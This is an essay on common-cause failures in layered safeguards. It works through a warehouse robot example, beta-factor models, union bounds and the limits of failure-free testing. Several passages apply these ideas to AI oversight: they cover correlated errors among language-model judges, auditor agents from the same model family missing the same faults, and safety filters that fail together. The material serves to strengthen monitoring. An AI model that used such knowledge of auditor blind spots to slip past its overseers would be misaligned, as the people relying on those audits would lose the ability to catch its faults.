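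The developers first list each safeguard's assumptions and mark any that appear more than once. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) do this for systems that use language models by comparing the base models, the data that shaped their behaviour, the tools they call, the filters around them and the computers that host them. An inventory of components would miss a false belief about the floor, so the developers should also ask what each safeguard's designers believed and where they got their information.

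Assumptions that would fail for the same reason belong in one group. "The wheels grip" and "the brake stops the robot within half a metre" are both false on polished stone, so listing them separately would count one cause twice. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) similarly groups the components of digital controls in nuclear plants by coupling factor.

Each group then needs a probability q that the assumption is false and a reach r, which is the probability that harm follows if it is. The corrected bound is

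P(harm) ≤ stated probability + q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …

Harm can happen while every assumption holds, which the stated probability covers, or while at least one assumption is false. By the union bound, the sum is an upper limit on the probability of harm even if the causes are correlated. If the developers don't know what happens when an assumption fails, they set r to 1, as in the δ + q bound for coverage.

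The numbers for the robot might look like this:

| Assumption | Probability it is false | Safeguards it disables | Reach | Added falls per million slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry concrete | 0.002 | traction control and brake | 0.01 | 20 |
| The parcel weighs at most 30 kg | 0.0004 | all three, half the time | 0.5 | 200 |
| The plan shows the stairs in the right place | 0.0001 | all three | 1 | 100 |

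The total, including the certified one in a million, is 321 falls per million slides, so the gap is a factor of 321. The belief about the floor is 20 times as likely to be wrong as the building plan, but it adds only a fifth as much risk because the gate still works on a slippery floor.

These figures are averages over many buildings and parcels. A plan is either right or wrong in a given building, so the 100 in the last row means that in one building out of 10,000, every slide beside the stairs ends in a fall.

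The procedure also works for assumptions that several states share, but the correction is often small. For example, the slow robot without safeguards had a certified fall rate of 2.4%, and it falls on 9.6% of trips over polished stone. If an assessor puts the chance of polished stone at 2%, the corrected rate, ignoring sampling error, is 0.98 × 2.4% + 0.02 × 9.6%, or 2.5%. A shared cause matters far more when the certified probability is very small, and developers usually arrive at such figures by multiplying probabilities together.

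### Three layers and the floor beneath them

Developers who can't list the shared causes can make a quicker estimate with a beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default common-cause model in standards such as IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. For three layers that each fail with probability p = 0.01, a beta factor of β gives

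P(all three fail) = [(1 − β)p]³ + βp.

With β = 0.05, the first term is about 0.9 in a million and the second is 500 in a million. Assuming independence gives one in a million, so the gap is a factor of about 500.

| Beta factor | All three fail, per million demands | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 101 |
| 0.03 | 301 | 301 |
| 0.05 | 501 | 501 |
| 0.1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

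The shared term sets a floor on the joint failure probability. If the developers halved each layer's failure rate to 0.005, the joint probability would fall eightfold under independence, to 0.125 in a million. With β = 0.05 it would only halve, to 250 in a million, and the gap between the two estimates would grow to a factor of 2,000. Adding a fourth layer to the original design would make joint failure 100 times rarer under independence, but with β = 0.05 it would lower the original 501 in a million by less than one in a million.

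Even the halving depends on the improvement removing shared failures as fast as separate ones. If the developers fix only separate failures, the shared cause still disables all three layers on 500 demands in a million, so the total barely changes and β rises to 0.1. Ordinary testing may well usually have this result, if Knight and Leveson were right that it finds individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings.

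The beta-factor model can also be too pessimistic. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat note in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* that it suits pairs of components but predicts lower reliability than engineers observe in larger groups. Suppose instead that no cause is certain to disable every layer, and that the layers' failure probability varies smoothly between easier and harder situations, following a beta distribution (unrelated to the beta factor). With the same average failure probability and a pairwise correlation of 0.05, all three layers fail on about 62 demands in a million. The gap is still large, but it is an eighth of the figure in the table, and each further layer would now help.

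Before adding a shared term of this kind, developers should check that the layers are substitutes for one another. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers for language-model agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. One checks the plan against the user's instructions and the rules, another checks whether the system is certified for its surroundings, and the last controls the agent's movements. Each layer covers a different danger, so the system is safe only if all three work. In any series system such as this one, correlated failures, such as those from a language model that several layers share, make the safety bound pessimistic but still valid.

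### Attempts to apply the method to AI

Ghanem and Al-Bander have come closest to using beta factors for AI. They ask how often an AI agent that audits another misses the same faults. Their measurement comes from an earlier study in which nine language models served as judges. Even though the models came from seven families, together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. This implies a correlation of 0.44 between their errors. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, the corresponding beta factor is 0.46.

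Under IEC 61508, the expected values for electronics of diverse design are 0.005 to 0.05, so the figure for language models is roughly ten times the top of that range. In the three-layer example, that figure would make joint failure about 4,600 times as likely as independence implies. In the audit, with the same figure, a second reviewer from a different model family catches 51% of the faults that the first missed, whereas an independent reviewer would catch 90%.

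Ghanem and Al-Bander call the transfer only indicative, because those judges graded text rather than auditing anything. They also say that a correlation between pairs can't establish a minimum rate at which all reviewers miss the same fault. In their model, that rate is 4.64% for nine reviewers if a shared cause makes them all fail at once. If some faults are merely harder than others, the same pairwise data are consistent with 0.94%. Researchers would have to test panels of at least three to tell these cases apart.

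Other work on AI risk borrows the structure of nuclear risk assessment more than its parameters. In the method from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), assessors trace paths from a system's abilities to societal harm. They choose an order-of-magnitude band for each likelihood and record the evidence and assumptions behind it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They warn that the classical method needs a list of failure modes in advance, which is hard to write for a language model that people use in open-ended ways. They also note that some cybersecurity risk models treat variables as independent. Bayesian networks, diagrams of how each event's probability depends on other events, can represent dependencies between variables, but experts struggle to supply well-calibrated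 numbers for them.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that linked risks invalidate approaches that add up individual failure probabilities. This is true if the sum is used as an exact estimate, but by the union bound, the sum is still a valid upper limit on the probability of at least one failure.

### Objections to an estimated beta factor

A beta factor measured on pumps should not be used in a certificate for language-model filters, because data on pumps are not evidence about learned models. Part of the reason, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, is that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts, and fine-tuning or a new release can change how it makes decisions.

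All the layers of a safety system fail together at least as often as any cause that disables all of them occurs. This inequality holds for pumps, programs and filters, so it carries over to AI systems. Measured correlations between AI systems suggest that values taken from pumps would usually be too low for AI.

A second difficulty is the lack of recorded events from which to estimate β for AI. Other industries have often had the same problem. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found 20 versions of the beta-factor model. Nine use failure records, nine use experts' assessments of a system's defences, which need no records, and two combine the approaches.

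AI developers can also produce some records themselves, because safety filters fail much more often than reactor pumps. Suppose they run three filters on the same 10,000 dangerous inputs. If each filter fails on 1% and β is 0.05, they would expect each filter to miss 100 inputs and five inputs to get past all three. Five events give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.016 to 0.12 for β. That range is wide, but even its lower end implies a joint failure rate well above one in a million, at least for inputs like those in the test.

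The probability that a shared assumption is false is harder to measure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for judging a development method by its record, which can also be used here. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier uses and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the shared assumptions behind 48 earlier certificates all proved true. The probability that the next certificate rests on a false one is then 1/50, or 2%. To reduce this to 0.1%, the developers would need 998 such certificates, all for cases similar to the new one.

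Perhaps the most serious worry is that an invented beta factor gives false precision. Ghanem and Al-Bander, for example, estimate that an internal audit using an agent from the same model family would report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but this figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as two of their assumed inputs vary. An audit with a differently built agent and tamper-evident records did better in every setting they tried, so that comparison is more trustworthy than the 5.9% estimate.

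Developers can report a range instead of a single value. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about how its failures divide between shared and separate causes, so it makes sense to fix p at 0.01 and vary β. As β rises from 0.01 to 0.3, the joint failure probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. Without any assumption about dependence, the upper limit is 1 in 100.

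An auditor can also ask how small β would have to be for the certificate to be roughly right. A claim of one in a million is correct to within a factor of two only if β is below 0.0001, which means that fewer than one in 10,000 of each layer's failures has a shared cause. The auditor doesn't need to choose a value for β to judge whether anyone could support that. Leaving out the shared term amounts to setting β to zero.

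### What failure-free trials can show

Developers could test the whole system instead of estimating β, and count how often all the layers fail together. If the true failure rate is r, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 10⁻⁶, this probability drops to 5% at about three million trials, so developers need that many without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. At one slide a minute, day and night, this would take the robot 5.7 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

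Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning. An assessor who starts with no particular beliefs about a program, and sees it run without failure for some period, should give it only an even chance of running that long again. If the assessor wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, most of the confidence has to come from beliefs held before the test. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), under some cautious starting beliefs, no amount of later success can restore the required confidence after one failure.

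Testing each layer separately and multiplying the results would need far fewer trials, but the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider three versions of a program that run once a second and vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the probability that the system fails in a given hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

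Failures can easily look independent in a test of moderate length when they are not. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. There would be a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure in a year of testing. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

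All these numbers refer to trials that are statistically representative of actual use, which Littlewood and Strigini stress test cases must be. If the robot's developers simulated three million slides with a concrete floor, parcels under 30 kg and the stairs where the plan puts them, they would expect about three falls. Real robots, averaged over many buildings, would fall about 960 times in the same number of slides. The simulation is built on the same three assumptions as the certificate, so its results can't count as evidence for any of them.

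Realistic trials can expose a large gap much sooner than they can confirm a tiny failure rate. With β = 0.05, all three safeguards fail together on about 500 slides in a million. If the shared cause varies from slide to slide, 6,000 slides with real floors and real parcels have a 95% chance of producing at least one such failure. At one slide a minute, the trials would take just over four days.

When a cause is fixed in each building, the developers need to sample many buildings. One staged slide beside the real stairs would probably show that the safeguards had failed to switch on, but even a million slides there would not test the plan of the next building. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one building in 10,000 has a wrong plan, the developers would have to check about 30,000 buildings.

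### Ways to narrow the gap

Developers can also use the list of shared assumptions to compare remedies. The next table applies several changes, one at a time, to the robot with three safeguards. Each net fails on one slide in 100 for reasons specific to that net, and the workers who hang it measure the stairwell themselves instead of relying on the plan.

| Change | Falls per million slides | Main cost |
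|---|---|---|
| None | 321 | |
| Second brake of the same design | 320 | another brake |
| Traction control and brake that also work on polished stone | 301 | slower driving on every floor |
| Net that holds the robot with parcels up to 30 kg | 201 | a net |
| Scale that catches 90% of overweight parcels | 141 | a scale and some refused parcels |
| Net that holds any load | 3.2 | a stronger net |
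| Certificate that states one fall in 1,000 slides | 321 | a weaker claim |

Designing for polished stone is one way to widen the uncertainty set. The designers no longer assume one type of floor, so they can remove floor type from the list of causes. For the robot without safeguards, the same widening would raise the certified fall rate from 2.4% to 9.6% unless the robot drove more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini note that other branches of engineering have long used design margins this way, preparing for more stress than they expect. Margins work for friction because engineers know which direction is worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often has no comparable measure of stress, and the same seems true of a language model's inputs.

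A runtime check lets a robot perform normally whenever the assumption being checked holds. Bensalem and colleagues describe a care robot whose plan includes three rooms. When one room closes for a clinical procedure, the layer that checks the surroundings blocks that part of the plan. It also lowers the speed limit in a dimly lit corridor. Such checks are relatively easy to add if a sensor can directly measure whether the assumption holds, but they cover only assumptions that somebody has listed.

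A layer that shares none of the listed causes reduces the total most. The strong net cuts every term by a factor of 100, while a net with the same weight limit as the other safeguards does not reduce the largest term. Even if the strong net failed one time in ten, it would bring the total down to 32, far lower than the more reliable net with the shared limit would. Dung and Mai draw the same conclusion for alignment research, where they would often prioritize techniques that fail under different conditions over more dependable ones that overlap with existing methods.

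Organisational separation is not enough, however. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an outside firm that audits an agent with the agent's own model family reports 8.9% of faults in the worst case. An in-house team that uses different models and a rule-based checker reports 51.6%, although it answers to the same management. These figures rest on assumed inputs, but they suggest that what the auditor's tools share with the system can matter more than who pays the auditor. Even a hand-written checker may read the same faulty data as the system or repeat an error in the specification. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly finds that sensors with different physical principles can often minimise, but not entirely eliminate, the influence of common factors on performance.

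Adding an explicit reserve to the stated probability takes the least work and makes nobody safer, but it corrects the claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so their doubt should be treated formally. Suppose the developers are 99% sure that the fall rate is below one in 100,000 and have no idea what it is if they are wrong. The strongest claim they can safely make is that the probability of a fall is no more than just over 1%, and nearly all of that figure comes from their 1% doubt.

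Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend an ample buffer for unforeseen risks, but whether it is ample depends on which number the developers apply it to. Benjamin and colleagues suggested a margin for spacecraft that, for new technology built in a hurry, adds nine times the known risk. Developers who apply that margin to the original certificate get only 10 falls per million slides, about a thirtieth of the risk from the causes already on the list. If they apply it to the corrected total of 321, they get 3,210 per million, or about one slide in 300.

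If a customer insists on at most one fall in a million slides, a reserve can't help. The developers would need the strong net, the scale and a survey of each building to correct its plan. Together these would reduce the risk from listed causes to 0.4 in a million, leaving 0.6 in a million for all the causes nobody thought to list.
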